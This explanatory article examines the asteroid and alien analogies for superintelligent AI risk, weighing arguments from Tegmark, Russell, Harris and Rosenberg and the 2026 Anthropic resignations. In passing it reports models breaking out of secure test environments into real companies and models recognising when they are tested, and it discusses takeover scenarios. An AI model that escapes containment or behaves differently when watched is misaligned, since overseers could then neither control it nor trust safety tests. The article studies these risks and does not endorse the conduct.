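# Comparing superintelligent AI to an asteroid strike or an alien arrival

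## What the two comparisons say and when they came into use

People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity often compare it to a threat from space, usually an asteroid or an alien civilisation. Scientists and writers have used these external-threat comparisons since at least 2014.

In the asteroid comparison, astronomers find a huge rock on course for Earth, years before the impact. Everyone would expect governments to drop other business and try to deflect it. People who use the comparison say that AI researchers have given a similar warning about superintelligent AI, and that governments have done very little. Many speakers borrow the plot of *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which politicians and the media dismiss two astronomers' warning that a comet is heading for Earth.

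In the alien comparison, a civilisation far more advanced than ours sends Earth a message saying it will land in a few decades. People would want to know what the visitors were after, and they would start preparing right away. Those who make the comparison say that superintelligent AI would also be a mind stronger than ours and may also arrive in a few decades or less, but hardly anyone is preparing for it.

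### Superintelligence, misalignment and framing

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at practically all intellectual work. A single system would outdo the best people at physics, law, programming and persuasion. Nobody has built one. The physicist Max Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, distinguishes it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the intellectual tasks humans can, including developing AI. That last ability is supposed to lead from AGI to superintelligence. Tegmark quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and AI companies now speak of recursive self-improvement.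 If Good was right, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, which is one reason people talk of an arrival. But superintelligence would come gradually if each improvement turned out harder than the last, and the process would then look much less like an asteroid strike or an alien landing.

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from those its makers or users intended. The word does not imply malice. Tegmark's example is the West African black rhino, which people drove extinct because they were cleverer and had other plans for its land and horns, not because they hated rhinos. Present-day systems provide smaller examples. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, pointed to models from several developers that had broken out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher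 resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, 2026).

Framing means presenting a subject in a way that emphasizes some features and obscures others. In an interview clip that aired in September 2026 and appears in ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 9-13-26* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that speaking of a 10 percent chance of disaster sounds like a roll of the dice. He preferred to describe a fork, with a very low risk along the right paths and possibly more than 10 percent along the wrong ones. Both descriptions can imply the same overall risk. If humanity were equally likely to take a path with a 2 percent risk and a path with an 18 percent risk (invented numbers), the overall risk would still be 10 percent. But picturing a fork leads people to ask who is choosing the path, rather than just wait for the result as they would with dice.

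### How an analogy carries its conclusions

Someone who draws an analogy reasons from a familiar thing, the source, to a less familiar one, the target. Here the source is the asteroid or the aliens, and the target is AI. The speaker first pairs their parts. In Tegmark's essay, the astronomers pair with AI researchers, the rock with superintelligence, and the mission to deflect the rock with an effort to steer AI in a safer direction. The speaker then takes something the audience already believes about the source, such as that we would launch the mission, and asks them to believe its counterpart about the target.

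Listeners usually take more from these comparisons than the speaker intends, because speakers don't list which features are meant to apply to AI. A listener who thinks of an asteroid also knows that nobody made it, that it threatens every country whatever their disputes, and that it will keep coming even if everyone stops work. The listener may assume any of these things about AI, even if the speaker never mentions them. The alien comparison can also suggest more than the speaker means, since aliens are imagined as having evolved somewhere else and already existing, and many films show them as hostile.

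For the comparison to support a conclusion, AI needs to share only the features of an asteroid that the conclusion depends on. The advice to start preparing early follows if the danger is very large, the warning is credible and the preparations take a long time. Both an asteroid and an epidemic can meet those conditions, even though they are different kinds of threat. The idea that nobody is responsible depends on the asteroid's natural origin, whereas people build AI. A listener can therefore accept the advice and reject the idea without inconsistency. To refute the comparison, a critic has to show that a difference between AI and an asteroid affects the conclusion.

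Most of the dispute over these comparisons concerns the six features below. The entries for AI are the contested ones.

| Question | Asteroid | Aliens | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the danger come from? | Space | Another civilisation in space | Laboratories and data centres on Earth |
| Does it have goals? | No | Yes, though people may not know what they are | Probably, according to those who warn of it; others doubt that it would have goals of its own |
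| Does it react to what people do? | No | Yes: it could bargain, hide or fight | Current systems react to people in limited ways; a superintelligence might do so far more ably |
| Do people know the date and the odds? | Yes, roughly, and tracking improves the figures | The date, if the aliens announce it; not the odds of harm | No agreed date, and experts' estimates of the odds differ widely |
| Who caused it? | Nobody | The aliens | The people who build it, pay for it and permit it |
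| What is the sensible response? | Deflect it | Prepare, learn what the aliens want, negotiate | In dispute: stop, slow down, or carry on while making it safe |

The rows on goals and reactions together describe non-human agency, the ability of something that is not human to pursue goals and respond to what people do. An asteroid has none, so deflecting one is a problem in mechanics. Aliens have it in full, and every human plan has to allow for their response. Where AI belongs depends partly on what existing systems are like. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that models know when people are testing them and think about being tested. If this one insider's description is accurate, it affects how far anyone can trust a safety test, but it does not settle whether a superintelligence would have lasting aims of its own.

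Astronomers can work out an asteroid's orbit from a series of observations, and from the orbit they can calculate its impact probability, the chance that it will hit Earth on a given date. Nobody can make an equivalent calculation for AI. In the usual alien story, the aliens announce when they will arrive. Both stories therefore include a notice period, the time between learning of a danger and its arrival, and without one, failing to act would not be foolish.

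### The main uses, by date

- **April 2014:** Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, in an article for the Huffington Post, imagine a text message from a superior alien civilisation that will arrive in a few decades.
- **2016:** The author Sam Harris, in a TED talk on losing control of AI, repeats the alien message and credits it to Russell, a computer scientist.
- **2019:** Russell, in his book *Human Compatible*, has the aliens write to humanity by email and receive an out-of-office reply.
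- **25 April 2023:** Tegmark, in an essay for TIME magazine, compares superintelligence to an inbound asteroid.
- **2025:** Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, compares AI to an alien fleet on its way to Earth.
- **13 September 2026:** Coxon, on American television, likens the creation of superintelligence to summoning an alien species.

Tegmark put his name to the alien comparison in 2014 and turned to the asteroid nine years later. He used the asteroid again when TIME asked him by email which science-fiction work best represents the likely future of AI, choosing *Don't Look Up*, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence". Coxon made his remark to ABC News, according to Life.ru's *«Довольно страшно»: Ушедший из Anthropic учёный сравнил супер-ИИ с разумом пришельца*, which printed it in Russian translation. The date given for the remark is that of his interview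 on the Sunday programme "This Week", which ABC News covered in *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026).

### The warnings of September 2026

Coxon had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous quantities of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that both companies were gambling with everyone's lives. The post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios, and over 150 million by 10 September, according to Fortune (2026).

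People inside the industry had said much the same before. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023 and compared their reach. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, his post complaining that safety had taken second place to products drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about one million in 48 hours. In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter asking for tools to slow the pace of development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300.

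This time colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on alignment (the effort to prevent misalignment), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. In the same article, Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Politicians from opposing camps took up the issue within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" while Bernie Sanders, on the left, worked on legislation to pause AI development. On 12 September Amodei published a letter in favour of slowing down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed. The next morning the presenter of "This Week" told viewers that extreme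 worry about the existential risk of AI "went mainstream" that week, according to the ABC News transcript.

A view count is a loose measure of attention, since one person can view a post more than once. Lichtenberg's explanation for the attention has little to do with the merits of the warning. Americans had turned against data centres in the months before, and 64 percent said in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that building them rapidly was not a good thing, so people were already receptive to a grim message about AI. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep running into it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's view count is no reason to believe him more or less than Sharma.

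Axios reports that critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of talking up the danger of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. The accusation is harder to make against Coxon, who left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, though he told Axios he still held equity in OpenAI. It is more plausible against the companies, both of which were preparing to sell shares to the public.

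The comparisons matter more now because many people have heard the warning but few can check it. Axios told its readers that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". The most capable models were still inside the companies, and Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate with no published calculation behind it. People who can't check the warning have to judge it by its source or by what it resembles. According to Punjabi Jagran's *'ਅਸੀਂ ਕਿਸੇ ਐਲੀਅਨ ਨੂੰ ਸੱਦਾ ਦੇ ਰਹੇ ਹਾਂ'!* (2026), Coxon said that an alien mind we do not fully understand is frightening enough without a definite scenario.

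## The case for the asteroid comparison

Few people can judge a forecast about AI, so the comparison starts with an asteroid, a threat most people know what they would want done about. Tegmark opens his 2023 essay by supposing that half of all astronomers give a large inbound asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He expects that humanity would hurry to deflect it. He then cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, though most of the researchers contacted did not reply. No effort comparable to deflecting an asteroid followed.

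### An argument about consistency

Used this way, the comparison does not try to prove from scratch that AI is dangerous. It asks people to treat two similar warnings alike:

1. If half of astronomers gave an asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of ending humanity, governments should make an urgent effort to prevent it.
2. Half of AI researchers give AI at least a 10 percent chance of ending humanity.
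3. AI does not differ from the asteroid in any way that would justify a weaker response.
4. So governments should make an urgent effort to prevent AI from ending humanity.

Hardly anyone would dispute what governments should do about the asteroid, though governments might fail to do it, as the one in the film *Don't Look Up* does. The 10 percent figure is easy to question, but the argument still works with a much lower one. It depends mostly on the claim that AI and the asteroid do not differ in a way that matters.

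A principle of risk management explains why a lower figure would be enough. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price writes that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes the risk in commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. The limit for AI should be lower because an AI catastrophe could kill everyone on Earth, far more people than a plane crash. A 10 percent risk is a million times the airline figure. If AI researchers had exaggerated the danger a thousandfold, the true risk would still be a thousand times that figure.

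One objection is that a researcher's 10 percent is worth less than an astronomer's, because it rests on judgement rather than a calculation from an orbit. Price replies that people often have to act on rough numbers. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, though they had no large trials to go on. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the NASA engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. Someone had to choose between launching and waiting without better figures. Price accepts that those who warned about the seals were better placed than AI researchers are now, because they had designed the part they were worried about, whereas nobody has yet built the machine that AI researchers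 fear.

Price also considers an objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If even tiny probabilities matter when the stakes are high enough, anyone could stop any project by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is fair, but it means the argument depends on the experts again. The exact probability hardly matters, but the argument requires a good reason to believe it isn't tiny, and so far the main reason is that many well-informed people think so.

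Another difference is that slowing AI means waiting longer for whatever good it would do, while deflecting an asteroid takes away nothing people want. The comparison also doesn't settle what "an urgent effort" means, which could be more research, stricter regulation or a complete halt. Someone who accepts every step of the argument could still reject the six-month pause in training that Tegmark supported in 2023.

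### What happens in *Don't Look Up*

The object in Adam McKay's film is a comet, though Tegmark calls it an asteroid, and David Sirota, who wrote the story with McKay, sometimes does too. A doctoral student, Kate Dibiasky, discovers it. Her adviser, Randall Mindy, calculates that it will hit Earth in about six months and is large enough to cause a mass extinction. The US president shows little interest, and the hosts of a morning television show treat the news as a bit of fun. The president launches a mission to knock the comet off course with nuclear weapons only when she needs to distract voters from a scandal.

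The mission is already under way when Peter Isherwell, a technology billionaire and one of the president's biggest donors, finds that the comet contains rare-earth elements worth trillions of dollars. She calls off the mission so that his company can break up the comet and collect the pieces, using technology that no independent scientist has reviewed. The public splits into people who fear the comet, people who want the mining jobs and people who say there is no comet. Russia, India and China prepare their own deflection mission, but it explodes on take-off. Isherwell's plan then fails, and the comet hits Earth.

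McKay and Sirota meant the film as a satire of the response to climate change. The idea came from Sirota's complaint that the media were behaving as if a comet were on its way to destroy everyone and nobody cared. When asked later how the film related to the pandemic, he told Jefferson (2022), in *Q&A*, that in both cases it was about people's reluctance to accept basic science and act on it.

Critics were divided over the film, but many scientists loved it. Tegmark writes that colleagues called it their favourite film ever, because it gave them comic relief after years of seeing their concerns and policy proposals ignored. The climate scientist Peter Kalmus wrote in the Guardian that it was the most accurate film he had seen about society's failure to respond to climate breakdown. Its appeal to people who have spent their careers giving warnings is understandable, because its scientists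 are right and everyone can eventually see the comet for themselves. But for the same reason, the film can't help anyone tell a sound warning from a mistaken one.

It also makes the case for action look easier than it is for AI. Mindy calculates that the comet will hit, whereas the argument about consistency starts from a 10 percent chance. The film's scientists also have a workable plan to deflect the comet, while Tegmark admits that AI safety researchers have so far failed to produce a trustworthy plan for aligning or controlling a superintelligence. If the film were closer to AI, the astronomers would be asking for time and money to work out how to deflect a comet that might miss.

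### Thirteen replies to an asteroid

Most of Tegmark's essay is a list of thirteen things people say about AI risk, each rewritten as a remark about an asteroid. They fall into six groups.

| Group | What people say about the asteroid | What they mean about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | There isn't one; we'll be fine if it hits; we have taken every precaution | Superintelligence is impossible; it would be kind or easy to control; the industry is already careful |
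| Delay | It won't hit for a long time; it will stop first; it will almost stop | AGI is decades away; progress will stall at AGI; current models won't improve themselves quickly |
| Distraction | Mentioning it takes attention from more pressing problems | Bias, job losses and surveillance should come first |
| Profit | It's too valuable to deflect; don't talk about it | Superintelligence would bring great benefits; talking about the risk invites regulation and funding cuts |
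| Rivalry | Let's make it hit the U.S. first | If America pauses, China will win |
| Resignation | We deserve it; it's the next stage of cosmic life; it's inevitable | Humanity isn't worth saving; AI is our natural successor; nobody can stop it |

Almost any reply to a warning about superintelligent AI sounds foolish when applied to an asteroid, because the reader already knows that the asteroid is real. The replies need to be tested without assuming that the danger is real.

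Tegmark uses the term "carbon chauvinism" for the claim that superintelligence is impossible because intelligence like ours can exist only in a brain. He argues that intelligence is a matter of processing information, and that it doesn't matter whether carbon or silicon atoms do the processing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on a chapter of *Human Compatible*, asks what evidence could possibly show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Both are good answers to someone who says that a superintelligence can't exist. But an astronomer who reports an asteroid has shown more than that asteroids are possible, because she has seen one heading toward Earth.

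As evidence that superintelligence was coming, Tegmark cited recent progress, including a Microsoft paper that found "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, a language model released that spring. In *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, Harrison Dupré objected that the paper had not been peer reviewed and read more like marketing, and that many experts expected AGI to come very late or never. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so her complaint about that paper has little bearing on the evidence today, though it does show how much of the 2023 case depended on extrapolating a trend.

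Tegmark argues more convincingly against the claim that the industry has already taken the necessary precautions. He lists four old rules for avoiding an intelligence explosion: don't teach a powerful AI to write code, don't connect it to the internet, don't let outside programmers build on it, and don't start an arms race. By 2023 companies had broken all four. If those were the wrong rules, anyone who says the industry is careful still has to name the precautions that replaced them.

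### Russell's asteroid and "too soon to worry"

In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that worrying about AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark answers with newer forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but later thought it might take 20 or less. This kind of answer is only as reliable as the latest forecast.

Russell had already given an argument that works even if superintelligence is a long way off. Suppose astronomers detected a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. The right time to start depends on when the danger arrives and how long the preparations take. If they took ten years, work could wait until 2059, but if they took fifty, it would have to start in 2019, the year Russell was writing. Nobody can say how long the preparations for superintelligence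 will take, so he thinks the work should begin at once.

Russell also turns Ng's joke around. The joke works because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. Russell suggests that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without thinking about what people would breathe when they got there.

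A decent reply to Russell is that early work is useful only if people know what they are preparing for. Fifty years before an impact, engineers would at least know that they had to deflect an asteroid. Nobody knew in 2019 what a superintelligence would be made of, and nobody knows now. Russell tries to get around this by proposing that researchers stop building systems that pursue a fixed objective, since people can't specify an objective completely and correctly. He thinks this is a flaw in the basic approach to AI rather than in any particular machine. If future systems don't fit his description, some of the early work will be wasted. But that waste matters little compared with the risk of extinction, and "too soon to worry" is one of the weakest replies on Tegmark's list.

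### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The worry about distraction is harder to dismiss. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. An expert quoted in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* was more careful, saying that Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom tell wonderful stories about how AGI might go wrong, which makes the subject easy to talk about but doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there. The same caution applies to the asteroid comparison, since an asteroid is far easier to picture than a biased hiring system.

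Tegmark says he wants more attention for present harms too, but that refusing to discuss superintelligence because of them is like refusing to discuss a real asteroid because it distracts from climate change. This is a fair point about priorities if the asteroid is real. But the critics also claim that people who hear about extinction come to care less about everything else, and that claim can be tested.

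Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style constant by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times.

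Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the second and third experiments, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms. A fall in those ratings would suggest that the headlines distracted people from these harms.

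| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | Not reported | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Seriousness if they happened (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

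The P-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines made no difference. These values are adjusted because testing many hypotheses will turn up some effects by luck, and researchers usually look for a figure below 0.05. Only one result points towards distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It just misses the 0.05 threshold, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger sample. The one clear effect on immediate harms, in the first experiment, was in the opposite direction. People who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing ordinary harm as well. Overall, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

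So five headlines about extinction don't make people forget about bias and unemployment. The experiments don't show the effect of months of such coverage. They also measured opinions, while much of the complaint about distraction concerns what journalists cover and what governments and funders spend money on. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Price grants that time and money are limited, but argues that anyone regulating AI has to deal with both kinds of risk, so it makes sense to plan for them together.

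Campaigners have another reason to talk about present harms, because warnings about extinction may be a poor way to get people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, the asteroid comparison has a problem as a campaign message, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

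### Profit, rivalry and resignation

In *Don't Look Up*, Isherwell treats the comet as too valuable to deflect because he wants to mine it. The same argument is stronger for AI, because nobody in the film needs the comet's minerals to stay alive, while Tegmark himself says that an aligned superintelligence might end disease and poverty. But he argues that those benefits come only if it is aligned. Russell makes the same point with nuclear power, whose growth collapsed after the Chernobyl disaster. From 1991 to 2010, the industry added about a tenth as much capacity each year as it had just before the disaster.

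This is a strong case for making AI safe first, as long as the delay is short and makes AI safer. A six-month pause postpones a cure by six months, whereas extinction means there is never a cure. But if the delay lasts thirty years, people who are ill now would die waiting.

Tegmark's other explanation under this heading, that companies and researchers keep quiet because they fear regulation and funding cuts, is badly out of date. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both publicly calling for slower AI development.

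Tegmark's line about making the asteroid hit the U.S. first is the funniest on the list and perhaps the least fair. He uses it against people who answered the call for a pause with "But China!", since no country would race to be hit by an asteroid. But he also writes that AGI could bring enormous wealth and power to some companies and governments, so a government might well want it first. He would say that the race won't stop at AGI, and that whoever reaches superintelligence will lose control of it. If he is right, the race is suicidal. But a government that thinks it has a good chance of keeping control will see an ordinary arms race, and the joke gives it no reason to reconsider.

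Deflecting an asteroid also takes only one success. In the film, either the American mission or the joint one might have saved everybody, including the countries that did nothing. But a country that stops developing AI isn't safe if another continues. Tegmark makes this point, writing that no player can pause alone. The need for every country to stop makes the problem much harder than the one the astronomers face.

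The remaining response is resignation, from people who regard AI as the next stage of cosmic life and don't mind if it replaces us. Tegmark answers that an AI we stumble into would probably lack anything like human consciousness or compassion, so it would be a poor heir. This is a guess, and someone could accept it and still be happy to see a better machine take over. His reply to people who say that humanity deserves to be hit works better here. They may think so, he says, but that doesn't entitle them to doom everyone else.

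He tells those who call superintelligence inevitable that nothing guarantees failure like not trying. By this point he has replaced the asteroid comparison with one to a cliff that humanity is racing towards. He is right that giving up makes the outcome more likely, but none of the thirteen replies establishes whether trying would work.

### What the film's co-writer said about AI

In April 2026 Sirota, a journalist and former speechwriter for Bernie Sanders, was a guest on *Doom Debates*, a podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, who believes that AI may soon wipe out humanity. Sirota had already talked to Tegmark about the proposed pause on his own podcast, *Lever Time*. The description of that episode called the probability of AI becoming the Terminator "small!"

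In *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*, Shapira compared himself to the film's scientists, but told the screenwriter, Sirota, that humanity might have a few years instead of six months. Shapira said he was only passing on a message from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in the field. Sirota agreed that the danger should be "front of mind". He said that American politicians were barely discussing AI, and that the Trump administration discussed it only to remove or block regulation. This made him feel he was "inside of our movie". He blamed short-term profit and the fear that China would build AI if America didn't.

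He recognised the film's politics, but he did not claim that the threat from AI was as real as the comet. He said that he wasn't a technologist and didn't feel qualified to judge how real the prospect of superintelligence was. He was also wary of the industry's forecasts of mass unemployment, since companies that want investment have a reason to make their technology sound powerful. This seems about the right way to use the film. McKay and Sirota know a good deal about how governments and television handle bad news, but their film is not evidence about what AI will do.

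Shapira then asked for his "P(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Sirota gave no number but said he was ultimately "not a doomer". Speaking off the cuff, he suggested this was because humanity had been able to blow up the world for about 80 years and hadn't done it. Shapira objected that a world about to destroy itself would look the same, with a series of near misses before the catastrophe. Sirota conceded the point. Eighty years without a nuclear war is some evidence that people can live with a dangerous technology, but the record is short, and nuclear weapons can't make their own plans, as a superintelligent AI could.

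Sirota was also hopeful because he expected any apocalypse to be slower than in the movies, with people like a frog in gradually heating water, and he wondered whether they might come to their senses in time. Shapira answered that AI could outpace us as completely as humans outpaced the animals, which had no time to evolve a defence. Sirota said he believed this. If so, he should have been less hopeful than he sounded, because people wouldn't have time to come to their senses. But he insisted that he meant the film as a caution, not a prophecy.

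When Shapira first asked him about superintelligence, Sirota had made a different comparison. He said it was terrifying in the same way as the idea of communicating with an extraterrestrial superintelligence, and that humans haven't treated other species well and had reason to fear the same treatment.

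## The case for the alien comparison

When Sirota moved from the comet to extraterrestrials, he added something his film doesn't have: an opponent that can think. A comet can't treat humans the way humans have treated other species, because it doesn't want anything from them. Aliens might. People who compare AI to aliens usually argue along these lines:

1. Someone far more capable than humans will probably arrive within a few decades.
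2. Nobody knows what the newcomers want, and it may conflict with what we want.
3. They will react to whatever we do, so we may be unable to correct our mistakes once they are here.
4. We know that they are coming.
5. So we should start preparing now.

The argument doesn't assume that the aliens are hostile. We don't know whether to build defences or plan a welcome, so we should try to find out their intentions and prepare in case they are hostile.

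### Why a mind is harder to deal with than a rock

If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, engineers can work out what went wrong and, if there is time, try again. They can also rehearse, as NASA did in 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into a harmless asteroid to see how far its orbit would shift. The lessons apply to a dangerous asteroid too, because asteroids can't learn from a test and change their behaviour.

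Aliens could learn from a failed attack, or watch a rehearsal and prepare for the actual attack. They could also behave well until it was too late to resist them. The asteroid comparison supports starting early because preparations take a long time. The alien comparison adds that preparing may become much harder after the aliens land. If Coxon is right that AI models know when people are testing them, they already resemble the aliens in this respect.

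Aliens who can react to us can also bargain with us. People who use the comparison hardly mention this hopeful side of it, perhaps because they think humans would have too little to offer. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, compares our position to that of ants. People step around ants on the pavement but exterminate them without a qualm when they want to put up a building, and the ants have nothing to trade for the site.

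The claim that we know superintelligent AI is coming is weaker than the alien comparison makes it look. The aliens' message is somewhat reassuring, since invaders who wanted surprise wouldn't write first. We have had no such message from a superintelligence, only forecasts from researchers who extrapolate from present systems. The alien argument therefore depends on expert forecasts, just as the asteroid argument does.

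### How the message changed

Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) worried in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that the film *Transcendence* would tempt people to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. In response, they imagined an alien civilisation telling humanity that it will arrive in a few decades, and humanity replying, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on".

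They put the joke in the reply and said almost nothing about the aliens except that the aliens were superior. They thought AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. They wanted more research, and complained that hardly anyone did it outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named. In the Huffington Post version, which the writer Calum Chace quotes on his blog, they asked everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", to consider what to do.

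Hawking and colleagues also wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. The alien comparison illustrates only the long-term impact, because nobody on Earth would control the aliens at any stage.

Their complaint about research is partly out of date, because AI companies now employ people to work on alignment. But preparations for a superintelligence can't have got very far if, as Hubinger admitted, Anthropic still has no plan for one.

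In Harris's 2016 version of the comparison, aliens tell the people of Earth to get ready because they will land in 50 years. He used it against researchers who said that superintelligence was too far off to worry about, arguing that nobody knows how long the preparations will take. Russell later made the same argument with his asteroid. The countdown to the aliens' arrival also adds a feeling of urgency, which Harris thought people lacked. He said that people are horrified by a talk about famine but tend to find death by science fiction fun. That is a good observation, but it also counts against his own example, because an alien landing sounds like science fiction.

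He also tried to show that the aliens really are on their way, using three assumptions:

- Intelligence is a matter of processing information in physical systems.
- People will go on improving their machines.
- Humans are nowhere near the highest level of intelligence possible.

If all three are true, Harris argued, people will eventually build something much cleverer than themselves, however slow the progress. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion could then follow. The argument is hard to fault, but it gives no date, and "eventually" could mean centuries. The alien message supplies a date. The assumption about improving machines is also a prediction about what people will choose, but Harris treats it almost as a law of nature, saying that there is "no brake to pull" and that something would have to destroy civilisation for progress to stop.

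Harris makes a better case for why a superintelligence would be hard to handle. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than the chemistry of the brain, he says, so a machine no smarter than a team of university researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. The arithmetic is right, but faster circuits don't make a whole system think faster by the same factor, and much of research is waiting for experiments. Still, his argument needs a far smaller advantage. A machine that thought only a hundred times faster than its supervisors would do nearly two years of work between weekly meetings.

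In *Human Compatible*, Russell turned the message into an email that gets an automatic reply. According to TIME's profile of him, the aliens write that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive the reply "Humanity is currently out of office". Nobody reads the email, whereas people in the 2014 version read the message but were unconcerned. The email version seems closer to what would have happened to a warning about AI in 2019, when few governments had anyone whose job was to read one.

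The email is more definite than Russell was about when superintelligent AI will arrive. Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review of the book, quotes him as saying that the arrival is inherently unpredictable and that his own timeline is about eighty years, which he thought more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. The reviewer took him to mean that there was still a lot of time and that he only wanted a few people to look into the problem. That is a modest request to make alongside a comparison to an alien landing. But Russell also thought that superintelligence could come quite suddenly if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing. In that case, a few people would have been far too few.

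By 2023 Russell thought people had started paying attention. That March, he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he told TIME that at the end of the month "humanity returned to the office". He was more optimistic on balance than ten years earlier, because governments were now willing to listen. But he also thought it had become much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe.

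TIME's profile says Russell spent the first half of his career hastening the arrival of the metaphorical aliens. Researchers can speed up the development of AI in this way, but nobody could hasten the arrival of real aliens.

### Aliens from a laboratory

In an early 2022 essay for Big Think, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg describes an alien species that many experts expect to arrive within 20 years, then reveals that it is AI and will come from a university or corporate laboratory. He argues that this origin makes it more dangerous than a species from another planet.

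Developers train AI on records of human behaviour, so a superintelligent one will know us from the start, whereas aliens from space would have to learn about us after they arrived. It will be able to read our expressions, predict our decisions and influence our opinions. Rosenberg thinks we would be terrified of a species that came in flying saucers with these abilities, but that we won't fear this one because its makers will give it a friendly face and teach it to say that puppies are cute. He expects us to hand it control of the power grids and the water supply before anyone notices the danger.

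Rosenberg calls it a common misconception that training on human data makes AI more like us. Engineers feed huge amounts of data to a simple algorithm, which makes millions of tiny adjustments to the system until it performs well. They don't write rules that make it behave like a person, and the result is too complicated for them to understand. He says such a system learns to know humans without becoming human, much as an actor can learn a part.

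Rosenberg is right that an AI could understand people very well without sharing their interests, as a confidence trickster does with his victims. But he needs to show that it will turn out this way, and he offers little support for that. He says that every intelligent creature we know of, from insects to whales, puts its own interests first. This isn't true even of insects, since worker honeybees die defending the hive. All of these creatures also evolved by natural selection, whereas engineers train AI to do what people ask. If he is wrong about AI's motives, the knowledge of people that makes it so frightening in his comparison would make it unusually helpful.

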